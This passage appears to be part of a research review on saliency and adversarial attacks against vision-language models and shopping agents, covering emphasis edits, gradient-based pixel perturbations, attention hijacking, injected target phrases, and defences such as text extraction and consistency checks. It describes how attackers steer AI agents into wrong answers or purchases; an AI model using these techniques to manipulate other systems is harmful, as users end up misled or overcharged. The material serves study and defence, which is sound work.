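The best evidence comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They gave 17 models pairs of products in an online shop and added a sentence below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" In the first set of pairs, the products differed somewhat in rating and price. In the second, they had the same rating. The third set used the same pairs as the second but also made the prices equal. The table shows how many percentage points the added sentence contributed to the rate at which models chose a product, averaged over ten sentences.

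| Model | Rating and price differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

The effect was larger in the last column than in the first for 15 of the 17 models. Only the prices changed between the second and third columns, which makes that comparison the most informative. For GPT-5, removing the price difference more than doubled the effect. When the ratings matched and the prices differed, GPT-5 was about 75 points more likely to choose the cheaper product, so the added sentence could change few of its choices.

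This experiment is seriously limited as evidence about emphasis because the agents read only the page's code and saw no images, and the added sentences are themselves content. At best, it shows how agents weigh a persuasive cue against price and ratings, and they might respond differently to a colour.

Even for sentences, the results don't prove that the cue is only a tie-breaker. A cue that added a fixed amount to a product's score, whatever the other product was like, would also change more choices when the scores were close, so both explanations predict larger numbers in the last column. Claude Sonnet 4 looks more like the fixed-bonus case, since the sentence shifted its choices by 37 points even when ratings and prices differed.

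### What a better position is worth in money

If emphasis only breaks ties, it should stop affecting the agent's choice as soon as the emphasised product costs more, but if it adds a fixed bonus, it should keep working until the extra cost outweighs the bonus.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated this trade-off for position and badges. They showed agents screenshots of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, badges, prices and ratings. They then fitted a model in which a product's score falls by c × ln(price) and rises by a fixed amount b if it has some advantage, such as a place in the top row. If the seller multiplies the price by m, the advantage exactly cancels the increase when b = c × ln(m), so

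m = exp(b / c)

For Claude Sonnet 4, b for the top row is 1.224 and c is 1.623, which gives m = 2.13. A product could cost 113% more in the top row than in the bottom row and keep the same score. The table gives the percentage price increase that cancels each advantage.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113 | 91 | 17 |
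| "Overall Pick" badge | 92 | 65 | 138 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35 | 67 | 28 |

If the top row were only a tie-breaker, all of these values would be close to zero. The exact values are uncertain because Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes moderate, so a doubling is probably an extrapolation. Still, the top row seems to be more than a tie-breaker for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

But emphasis alone may not explain the effects of the badge and the top row. The badge is also an endorsement. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list and no images, and the agents still strongly preferred certain places in the list, so the researchers concluded that the position effect doesn't come from vision. The agents may have learned that shops put better products first.

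Newer models show one small sign of a visual position effect. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models simulated shoppers in front of a four-level shelf, with the products rotated through the levels. With no preference, the first product noticed would be on the bottom shelf 25% of the time. For GPT-6 Luna, it was there 21% of the time when the shelf was described in text and 15% when it was shown as an image. Qwen3.8-Flash showed a similar gap, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed none. These models weren't operating a browser, and noticing a product first isn't the same as buying it.

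The price equivalent of colour is only a rough guess. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, background colours raised the click rate from about 31% to 42% on average, which corresponds to a b of about 0.5. If their agents were as sensitive to price as the three in the table, this effect would offset a price increase of 26% to 37%. But nobody has measured their price sensitivity, and clicking to look at a hotel costs the user nothing, so the true figure for purchases could be much lower.

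### Raising the price of the highlighted product

A direct test would measure that figure by making the highlighted product more expensive until the agent stops choosing it. The simplest version uses two listings of the same product, with equal ratings and delivery times, so that any extra cost is a pure loss to the user:

1. Show both listings at the same price and in the same style, swapping their positions between runs.
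2. Raise the price of one listing in steps, say by 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and record how often the agent picks it at each step.
3. Repeat every step with a coloured background on the dearer listing.
4. Repeat them again with the same background on both listings, to check that colour alone doesn't disturb the agent's comparison of prices.

The highlight's effect is the gap between the curves with and without it. In a hypothetical example, one listing costs 10% more than the other. An agent picks the more expensive listing 20% of the time when neither is highlighted, and 60% of the time when the more expensive one is highlighted. The highlight therefore raises the rate by 40 percentage points, with the user paying 10% more whenever the agent picks that listing. If the curves differ only when the prices are equal, emphasis acts only as a tie-breaker for that agent.

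The unhighlighted runs matter because agents make mistakes about price even without a highlight. When Allouah and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 a set of products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, it failed to choose the cheapest one in about 9% of runs. Without unhighlighted runs for comparison, a tester would blame the highlight for such errors.

Small price increases are also worth testing, because Cherep and colleagues found that agents often respond much more to which product is cheaper than to how much cheaper it is. For such an agent, the highlight might stop working at a 1% price increase or still work at 50%, and a test that started at 20% could miss the difference.

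Tests should also vary the agent's instructions. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices. An agent that pays extra for a highlighted product when asked for a "good" one may therefore ignore the highlight when asked for the cheapest. No one seems to have run the full test for colour or size with either instruction.

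## How saliency attacks differ from optimised adversarial perturbations

When a site owner colours a hotel's listing, people can see the change. A conventional adversarial attack would instead make tiny pixel changes, computed to make the agent click on that hotel, and the page would look almost the same.

Optimised adversarial attacks on models that combine images and text go back to at least 2017, when it was unclear whether a model's attention and its ability to locate objects would protect it. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen et al., 2017) found that they didn't, with success rates above 90%. In one example, a captioning model still located the plates in a photograph but labelled all of them "a window on a building". So a perturbation can change a model's description of a region without shifting the model's focus away from it.

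### One step of the calculation

The attacker chooses a target text t and a limit ε on how far any colour value in the image x may move. The aim is to find a changed image x′ that makes the model as likely as possible to answer the question q with t:

maximise P(t | x′, q), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. The model generates its answer piece by piece, so P(t | x′, q) is the product of the probabilities of the pieces of t, each given the image, the question and the pieces before it.

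To take one step, the attacker runs the model and computes the gradient. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction of change that makes t more likely. Every value moves a small distance α in that direction, and any value that has gone past the limit returns to it:

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇P), x − ε, x + ε)

The clipping is called projection. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, ε is 8 and α is 2, so the value may range from 112 to 128. After four upward steps it reaches 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so projection returns it to 128. An attack usually repeats the step and projection a few hundred times. Each change is tiny, but an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels has 3 million colour values, and all of them can shift the answer in the same direction.

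In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), this basic procedure failed to make the open model LLaVA produce exact sentences. With a smoother version of the limit and a better optimiser, the attack forced the chosen text about 90% of the time on four open models, over 500 combinations of prompt, image and target.

### What a distance limit leaves out

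The limit ε stands in for "a person wouldn't notice", but it works badly for emphasis. On a white page of 1000 by 1000 pixels, a red outline 5 pixels thick around a region of 200 by 100 covers 3,100 pixels, or 0.3% of the page. It changes two of the three colour values in each of those pixels by the full 255. The table compares the outline with noise that changes every colour value on the page by 8.

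| Measure of distance | Noise at 8/255 | Red outline |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any colour value (L∞) | 8 | 255 |
| Share of pixels changed (L0) | 100% | 0.3% |
| Average change over all colour values (L1) | 8 | 0.5 |
| Root-mean-square change (L2) | 8 | 11.6 |

Whether the outline counts as a small change depends on which measure the tester uses. Its largest change is 32 times the limit, but its average change is about 15 times smaller than that of the noise. Xu and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change to 20, which the outline would satisfy if their average covers every colour value.

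Switching to another of these measures wouldn't help much, because none of them depends on where the changes are. Moving the outline from option b to an empty part of the margin, or scattering its 3,100 red pixels over the page, leaves all four numbers the same, although b no longer stands out.

Most emphasis edits also exceed the limits that researchers set on adversarial perturbations. Even the weakest red in Ide and colleagues' coloured-word experiment changed one colour value by 34 steps, more than twice the common limit of 16. A very slight blur or tint could fit within such a limit, but a highlight noticeable at a glance usually can't.

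### Perturbations that redirect attention

Some optimised attacks target the model's attention directly, but they differ from saliency attacks because they don't make anything look more prominent to a person.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a weakness of ordinary perturbations, which often stop working when the user asks a different question from the one they were optimised for. They noticed that when an attack succeeded, the words of the answer drew more on the image than on the question, and that this pattern broke down when the attack failed. Their method therefore raises the probability of the target text and also penalises answers that draw too little on the image compared with the question.

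The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the target text character for character, at a limit of 16/255.

| Model | Attack | Question used in the attack | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | Basic gradient attack | 93 | 34 | 4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | Attention hijacking | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Basic gradient attack | 27 | 12 | 2 |
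| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attention hijacking | 88 | 79 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Basic gradient attack | 69 | 52 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention hijacking | 98 | 86 | 67 |

The improved attack from 2025 was just as fragile as the basic one. On InternVL-2.5, its success rate fell from 94% to 4% on rephrased questions and to almost zero on unrelated ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also ran their attack on InternVL-2.5 without the attention penalty, and success on unrelated questions dropped from 99.6% to 14%. The penalty raises attention to the image as a whole, compared with the text, and favours no particular region, whereas a red circle makes one part of an image stand out.

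Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, used perturbations to hide one object from a model while keeping it visible to people. They aimed to protect the privacy of people who want to share a photograph without exposing everything in it to a VLM. The attack reduces the attention weights and the vectors of the patches that show the object. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model still detected under attack. Without an attack, the models detected all of them.

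| Model | Attack on weights only | Attack on vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

For InstructBLIP, reducing the attention weights had almost no further effect once the vectors had been made smaller. Much of the success of an attack designed around attention may therefore have another cause.

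These figures come from runs with no limit on the size of the perturbation. With a limit of 20/255, InstructBLIP still detected 40% of the objects and BLIP-2 31%. The models' captions also changed considerably, scoring between 0.30 and 0.51 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same. Some of that change is intended, because the hidden object should disappear from the caption. The objects also took up over 60% of the image on average, which left little else to describe.

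Attackers can also use attention to choose which parts of an image to perturb. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) took an attention map from one open model and perturbed the regions with the most attention first, then the next most. They tested the attack on five closed models without access to their internals. It succeeded on 35% of images for Gemini 3 Pro, 42% for GPT-5 mini and 68% for GPT-4.1, with the other two models in between. These rates were 6 to 16 percentage points higher than those of the best rival method on each model. The strongest rivals chose their regions at random.

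The attention map predicts where small pixel changes have the most effect, which is some evidence that attention maps carry useful information despite attention sinks. The map was worse at predicting where attention would move after an attack. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

People can notice attacks that use coloured light, unlike most attacks of this kind. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a half-transparent coloured triangle to photographs to imitate lamplight on the scene. A search procedure chose the triangle's position, shape and colour for each photograph. When four CLIP models had to pick the right label from 80, the triangle reduced their accuracy from 93–98% to 11–36%.

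The triangle of coloured light is visible, but this still isn't a saliency attack as defined here. The search was set up only to make the right label less likely and did not target a particular wrong answer. The light can also cover part of the object, which changes the content. The search could test thousands of triangles per photograph, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary patch of coloured light would do.

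### What each attacker needs and gets

The table compares the two kinds of attack on six points.

| | Optimised perturbation | Emphasis edit |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The target model's weights, or open models similar to it | Control of the image and a guess at the question |
| Visibility to people | Often faint, clearer on plain areas | Usually obvious |
| Control over the output | Any chosen text, given the weights | Mostly answers that the image or question already offers |
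| Transfer between models | Weak for exact text, moderate for the general meaning | The same edit works on some models and not others |
| Survival of compression | Partial | Likely, but not checked |
| Deniability | Usually poor | Likely good, but not checked |

Most of the high success rates for making a model output exact text depend on having the target model's weights. When Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised images on InternVL-2.5 and showed them to other open models, neither their attack nor the three rival methods transferred well. Kwak and colleagues optimised against three versions of CLIP and did much better on closed models, but they set an easier goal. They counted an attack as successful if another language model rated the resulting caption's similarity to the target text above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A caption can meet that threshold by being about roughly the right subject,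 which is much less than reproducing a chosen sentence. Chance similarity can't explain much of their result, though, because the weakest rival method succeeded on at most 1% of images.

Emphasis edits don't need tuning to a model, but they don't work equally well on every model. The marks that misled Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nearly every polygon misled Qwen3.5-9B on a sixth of them. An attacker who can't query a model can't tell how often the marks will mislead it.

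Optimised perturbations give an attacker more control over the output than saliency attacks do, because they can make a model produce text that has nothing to do with the image. Wang, Liu and colleagues forced lists of up to 60 random words with over 90% success on the original question. On a multiple-choice question about a capital city, a filled bubble beside "Sydney" can make a model answer "Sydney", but it can't make the model print a web address that appears nowhere on the page. The bubble also has no obvious effect on an unrelated question, such as how many options there are. However, the attacker doesn't have to know how the user will phrase the question about the capital.

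The attacks that transfer best to closed models can change each colour value by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range, although researchers usually call adversarial perturbations imperceptible. The average signal-to-noise score of Kwak and colleagues' images corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps per colour value. They measured visibility with formulas rather than by asking viewers. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that their perturbations, which had no such limit on their size, showed most on uniform areas. If limited perturbations behave the same way, they would be easiest to see on documents and web pages, which are mostly blank background.

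**Compression and screenshots.** Wang, Liu and colleagues applied ordinary image processing to their finished attack images. On unrelated questions, success fell from 99.6% to 62% after JPEG compression, 70% after rotation or added noise, and 74% after cropping. They didn't test screenshots. A screenshot at the original size could preserve every pixel, while one at another size would blend neighbouring pixels and probably weaken the attack more.

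A thick red outline remains visible after compression or a screenshot, so its effect should last. The effects of thin marks and small changes in shade are less certain to last. Compression alone changed accuracy in the marker tests by Feng and colleagues, so a tester would need to compress the unmarked images in the same way.

Intent is harder to prove in a saliency attack than in an optimised perturbation. A coloured background or a large font has many innocent explanations, and a designer may honestly have chosen it for human readers. Noise computed to make a model write a particular sentence is hard to explain innocently, although noise that hides a region might have a legitimate privacy purpose. Having an innocent explanation doesn't make a saliency edit harder to find, and the experiments on models don't show whether human reviewers would consider it suspicious.

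### Disturbing an answer and choosing it

A high success rate may show only that the answer changed, not that the attacker's target phrase appeared in it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) examined how much this distinction matters for universal attacks, which optimise one pattern to work with many prompts. They optimised perturbations for seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", and applied them to seven images at a limit of 16/255. They asked four small open models ordinary questions about the clean and altered images, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. They scored each pair on how far the answer had changed and whether it contained anything from the target phrase.

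| Outcome | Share of pairs, % |
|---|---|
| Wording of the answer clearly changed | 66.4 |
| Meaning changed substantially or completely | 46.6 |
| Any content related to the target | 0.756 |
| Target phrase present, word for word or nearly | 0.030 |

The bottom row covers just 2 answers, both containing the web address. The row above covers 50 answers, 31 of which contained only a loosely related fragment, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was a claim about a stolen election. In a stronger case, when the target was "tell me your card number", the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number.

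BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and accounts for most of the unchanged answers, because its answers never changed. Among the other models, over 99% of answers changed in wording, and 1.1% contained something related to the target. Liu and Lao suggest three possible reasons for BLIP-2's resistance, including the way it shrinks images and compresses them into 32 vectors, but didn't test which is right.

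The study compared altered images with clean ones, not with images carrying random noise of the same strength, so we can't tell from the 66.4% figure how much of the change came from the optimisation.

Perturbations can deliver a chosen phrase more often than the low injection rate suggests. At the same limit, Wang, Liu and colleagues got exact matches on most unseen questions. But they optimised each image directly on the model they attacked, while Liu and Lao used a separate generator to turn their pattern into noise that could be added to any photograph. That generator comes from an earlier attack, AnyAttack, which succeeded on only 2% to 7% of images when Kwak and colleagues tried it on closed models. The audit is therefore better evidence about measurement than about the limits of the attack. Counting changed answers as successes would have made this attack look about 90 times more effective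 than counting related content.

Some studies of emphasis measure movement towards a chosen result. Rahimiakbar and colleagues counted how often a model chose the endorsed wrong colour, Ide and colleagues counted answers that contained the decoy, and Yu and colleagues counted clicks on the restyled item. Accuracy losses, like those on Distract-Bench, and the stability scores for VLM judges show only that something changed.

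When answer options are marked, even the right count needs the neutral-mark control, because a disturbed model that guesses among the three wrong options of an exam question will pick the marked one a third of the time. The control matters much less in the audit, where a disturbed model is very unlikely to write "visit www.example.com" by chance.

### A perturbation that beats the user's budget

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked agents that shop from screenshots for users who set a price limit. Their perturbation pushes the encoding of a product's image towards the encodings of things associated with low cost and good value, without changing the price on the screen. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time when they had access to the models' weights. It succeeded about 35% to 41% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they could attack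 only by transfer.

Breaking a clear price limit is plainly a mistake, so this is stronger evidence of harm than clicking a coloured hotel listing when the user asked for the "best" one. But the transfer test used a simplified task in which the agent picked a point on a single screenshot. All three of those models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Qian and Kang tested two defences. Robust encoders, vision encoders built to withstand perturbations, only partly lowered the attack's success rate. Combining them with Verify-then-Act brought it below 10% but also reduced accuracy on clean pages. Since the encoders weren't enough by themselves, verification must account for much of the improvement. If it works by checking the written price against the budget, it could also help against highlights, because neither a highlight nor a perturbation changes the price.

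### Would training against noise help?

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training. Developers generate perturbed images during training and teach the model to give the right answer to them anyway. Formally, they look for weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation δ within the limit:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ, q), y*), where the maximum is over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

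Here L is a penalty for wrong answers and y* is the right answer. There is little reason to expect this training to stop a model from following a highlight, because it covers only images within ε of the original, and the red outline and even the weakest of the coloured words are far outside that limit. A model could answer correctly on every image within the limit and still choose whichever option has a filled bubble.

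Raising ε enough to include the outline doesn't solve the problem, because a limit of 255 would allow any image to become any other, including one with a different correct answer. Training the model to keep its original answer on such an image would be a mistake. Useful training would have to include marked images, labelled with the same correct answers as the unmarked originals.

The possible reasons a mark works suggest that noise training would do little against emphasis. If a model has learned that ticks go with right answers, noise gives it no examples of ticks beside wrong ones. If the mark draws processing to the option beside it, an encoder made more stable by noise training will still represent a large, clear mark, and may do so very reliably. Noise training could help if the mark disturbs how the model encodes nearby text, but those errors aren't an effect of emphasis, and researchers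 can measure them with a neutral mark in the margin.

A test could compare two versions of the same VLM, one with an ordinary vision encoder and one with an encoder trained to resist noise. Both would answer the same questions with no mark, with a mark beside a wrong option, and with the same mark in the margin. If the argument above is right, the robust encoder would reduce the errors caused by the margin mark but not the extra errors caused by moving it beside the wrong option. It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison. Qian and Kang tested robust encoders only on pixel perturbations, so their results don't show whether the prediction holds.

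## Defences, and the information that emphasis carries

A model that ignored every mark would be immune to most saliency attacks, but it would also miss useful information, such as a teacher's tick beside the right answer or a lawyer's highlight on an important clause. A good defence has to stop marks meant to mislead the model without losing too much of the information in legitimate ones.

### When following a mark is correct

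Suppose a model reads a four-option question and gives A a probability of 0.8, B 0.1, and C and D 0.05 each. Then it finds a mark on B. The model knows that whoever made the mark picks the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise one of the three wrong options at random. If B is right, the chance of a mark on B is 0.8. If B is wrong, the chance is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | mark on B) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.067) ≈ 0.57

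The probability that A is correct falls to 0.38, so the model should now answer B, even though A will sometimes be right. If the marks were placed at random, B would have a 0.25 chance of being marked whether or not it was correct, so its probability of being correct would stay at 0.1.

Following a mark is therefore an error only when the model gives its source more weight than the source's reliability justifies. In this example the mark multiplies the odds of B by 12, which isn't enough to overturn strong evidence. If a model can detect that a polygon is purple, it might give "red" a probability of 0.1%, and the same mark should raise that to about 1.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tendency to call purple polygons red is therefore hard to defend as sensible deference to the mark.

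A model usually doesn't know who made a mark, so it has to rely on how trustworthy such marks are in general. If honest marks are right 80% of the time and attackers mark only wrong options, attackers would have to make about 69% of all marks before a mark stopped being useful evidence. Following marks can therefore be a good policy on average and still give an attacker what he wants on the documents he targets. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also note that marks can help a model find the region a question refers to, which is another reason not to ignore them all.

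How much trust a mark deserves depends on its source. A filled bubble deserves nearly complete trust on an official answer key, about as much as the pupil's past results warrant on an exam paper, and hardly any on an image from an anonymous user. The pixels could be identical in all three cases, so the model needs other information to identify the source.

Struck-out text usually means that something no longer applies. If a price list has "£400" crossed out and "£450" beside it, a reader needs the line to know which price is current. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) lists strikethrough among the meaningful formatting that software often drops when it converts documents. But a strikethrough may have no effect if the person who added it can't change the terms alone, as when a tenant crosses out the rent on his own copy of a lease.

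A reviewer's red line under a figure suggests that someone competent doubts it. That is useful if the reviewer is independent, but the supplier who wrote the report can underline a competitor's figure in the same way.

Faded small print is different because the fading isn't evidence that the words matter less. Whoever drafts a contract chooses which terms to print in pale grey, and a cancellation fee printed in grey is still binding. A model should ignore the styling in this case.

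### What disappears with the styling

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured what a model loses when software discards colour. They scanned 6,462 Word files of policies and procedures. About a third contained deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that states an obligation. They gave models up to 79 of these documents and asked for every requirement the author had singled out for special attention. The right answers were the requirements in red or highlighted text.

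The score is again F1, which here combines the share of marked requirements that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.690 with a converter that kept the formatting and 0.075 with plain text.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra also removed one kind of formatting at a time. Removing colour cut the score on colour-marked documents from 0.699 to 0.214, and removing highlights cut the score on highlight-marked documents from 0.659 to 0.128. Removing bold, italic, monospace or strikethrough made no measurable difference.

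They attribute the lack of effect to these styles being too common to be informative. That is plausible for bold, since one document had over a thousand bold markers, but not for strikethrough, which authors had applied by hand in only 35 of the 6,462 files. A simpler explanation is that the task defined the right answers by red text and highlights, so bold or strikethrough could help only where they coincided with those. Strikethrough could matter a great deal for a question about which rule is still in force. Plain-text conversion of 28 tracked revisions lost the value in 16 cases and kept only the outdated one in 3.

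The models also received the cues as written tags, such as the colour code for red, rather than as pixels, so the experiment measures how much information the colour contains, not how well a VLM picks it up from an image. Because the question was about what the author had singled out, colour was part of the content in the sense used here. Removing the colour may not affect the answer to a question about the notice period in the same document.

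The more worrying result for a defence that strips styling is that the model guessed instead of reporting that it couldn't tell which requirements were marked. Docling, a widely used converter, drops colour. With its output, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% when it had the formatting. A system that strips styling should probably tell the model so, though nobody seems to have tested whether that stops the guessing.

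Explaining what a cue means helped a little. In a test planned in advance, labelling red text as a critical warning raised the average score per document by 0.085 compared with showing the colour alone. The result was barely significant and held for three of six models. The label is also reliable only if the author is honest. If a supplier colours his own sales claims red, the converter labels them as critical warnings, which helps him influence the model. A label recording who added the colour might avoid this.

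### Removing the styling anyway

Changing the prompt is the easiest defence, but asking for the evidence first and warning a judge about superficial edits have both done little to stop models following marks. Removing the marks is a more direct defence.

One defence is to redraw the document in a single font, size and colour before the model reads it. This would restore faded text to full contrast and remove highlighting and coloured lettering. It wouldn't change the order of the text, which affects some models more than colour does, and it can't be done to a photograph of a kitchen or a retina. No one seems to have measured how many saliency attacks it stops.

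Redrawing documents may also lower accuracy on those that contain no attack. In tests for *Reading, Not Thinking*, models read real pages from scientific papers and Wikipedia better than clean synthetic versions of the same text, probably because real pages look more like their training data. Most models kept their accuracy when images shrank to half size, but accuracy fell quickly below that. These results and the large differences between fonts suggest that redrawn documents should use an ordinary font and size.

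The other way is to extract the text from the image and answer from the extracted text. *Reading, Not Thinking* compares three procedures on the same images of exam questions. The model either answered directly, copied out the text and answered in the same reply, or copied out the text and then answered from the copy in a fresh run. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC contains school science questions.

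| Model | Test | Direct | One reply | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU | 91.1 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | ARC | 92.2 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 72.3 | 34.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | ARC | 91.4 | 44.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |

Only the two-run procedure matters as a defence, because it alone keeps the marks out of the run that produces the answer. It more than doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K but lowered its ARC score by 20 points, and it lowered GPT-5.2's GSM8K score by 17 points. It also badly hurt several models' performance on programming tasks, because copying the text lost the indentation that code depends on. Defenders would have to test it on their own models and documents.

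None of these images contained a misleading mark. The nearest evidence of protection comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), where defences based on extracted text most consistently reduced attacks that hide instructions in images, but did not eliminate them on every model. Emphasis should be easier to remove, because text extraction keeps an injected sentence but drops a yellow background. However, a tick or a filled bubble may be extracted as a character.

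### Page code as well as pixels

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, to 55 live shopping and service sites and tested web agents on them. Three agents used the open-source program Browser Use, which supplies the page's code and a screenshot with boxes drawn around buttons. Two had only the screenshot. The table shows the percentage of the time that each agent, and a group of 29 people, avoided four of the designs.

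| Agent | Input | Pop-up ad | Disguised ad | Preselected option | Unwanted option as the prominent button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Code and screenshot | 100 | 69 | 37 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code and screenshot | 97 | 45 | 13 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code and screenshot | 93 | 47 | 33 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot | 66 | 84 | 19 | 100 |
| OpenAI CUA | Screenshot | 66 | 84 | 24 | 95 |
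| People | – | 86 | 60 | 44 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gives the best comparison because it was tested both with and without the page's code. With the code, it avoided more pop-ups but far fewer disguised ads. Guo and colleagues looked at the recordings to find out why. Many pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see in the screenshot, but Browser Use found it in the code and put a box around it. With disguised ads, Browser Use sometimes put a box around the fake button and left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. In those cases, the defence had in effect made its own emphasis edit, which drew attention to the fake button.

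These differences are only suggestive. Each figure for the two kinds of ad is based on roughly 30 tasks, and no difference between two agents on a single design was statistically significant after correction. The two versions of Claude also ran in different programs with different prompts.

The last column is the closest to a saliency attack. In one example, a free trial offer had a bold main button and a plainer "No thanks" button. The agents nearly always picked the plainer button, so prominence can have caused very few mistakes. This is consistent with the experiment in which a coloured background changed which hotel an agent clicked, because that agent had no criteria for the "best" hotel, whereas here the user hadn't asked for a subscription. Clear instructions may protect an agent against a bright button better than page code does. Checking the price against the user's budget before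 buying should help for the same reason.

### Comparing answers across restyled copies

A system could also keep the original styling, ask the same question about the original and a plain copy, and flag the document if the answers differ. Nobody seems to have tested this against emphasis edits, but Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, tested the underlying idea on charts. They redrew each chart's data in eight other styles and measured how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers agreed.

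Agreement across styles was a fairly good sign of a correct answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher agreement about 79% of the time. But of 900 answers, 97 were wrong and still stable across styles. If a model misreads an axis the same way whatever the colours, restyling can't reveal the mistake.

The check also misses an attack whose effect survives the restyling, so the copy has to remove the emphasis rather than just change its colour. A red tick redrawn in blue may mislead the model in both copies, and the matching answers would then wrongly count as reassurance.

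Khanbayov and Kurban had more success by changing the data. If every value in a chart doubles, a correct reading should double too. This check caught 54% of the stable wrong answers while flagging 14% of the correct ones. A similar test for an exam question with one option visually marked would move the four answers to different letters and leave the mark where it was. A model that can answer the question should switch to the correct answer's new letter, while one relying on the mark will keep choosing the same letter.

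*QuISE* (2026) defends against typographic attacks by making two edited copies of the image and accepting a new answer only if both copies give it. Changing the meaning of the inserted text worked better than changing its appearance. An emphasis edit often has no inserted text to rewrite, so it's unclear how much of this applies to emphasis attacks.

Even a check that works well will raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents carry an attack, and that the check catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other documents. It flags 8 attacked documents and about 50 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are real is

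8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. At the 14% rate from the chart experiment, only about 5% of the flags would be real. But if 100 of the 1,000 documents were manipulated, 64% of the flags would be real at the original 5% rate. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system and on the consequences of a flag. It may be worth reading 58 loan applications to find 8 manipulated ones, but it isn't worth blocking 50 honest applicants to stop those 8.

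The false alarm rate may also be higher than 5%, because VLM answers change with harmless changes in markers, fonts and compression. Some answers *should* change when the styling is removed, because the author's highlighting was part of what the user was asking about. The check shows that a highlight changed the answer, but not whether the highlight was useful or hostile.

### Training a model to resist distraction

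Defences can also change the model. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a model must answer a question about one image when it is also given irrelevant ones. With five irrelevant images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 13.1 points. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, so the loss didn't come only from using the wrong image.

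To find out how the distractors caused errors, Huynh and colleagues blocked particular attention connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28. They counted how many of the answers that the distractors had made wrong became correct, and how many of the answers that had stayed correct became wrong.

| Blocked connection | Repaired, % | Damaged, % |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56 | 5 |
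| From distractors to the text | 47 | 5 |
| From distractors to the position that produces the answer | 3 | 2 |
| From everything earlier in the prompt to each image | 10 | 57 |

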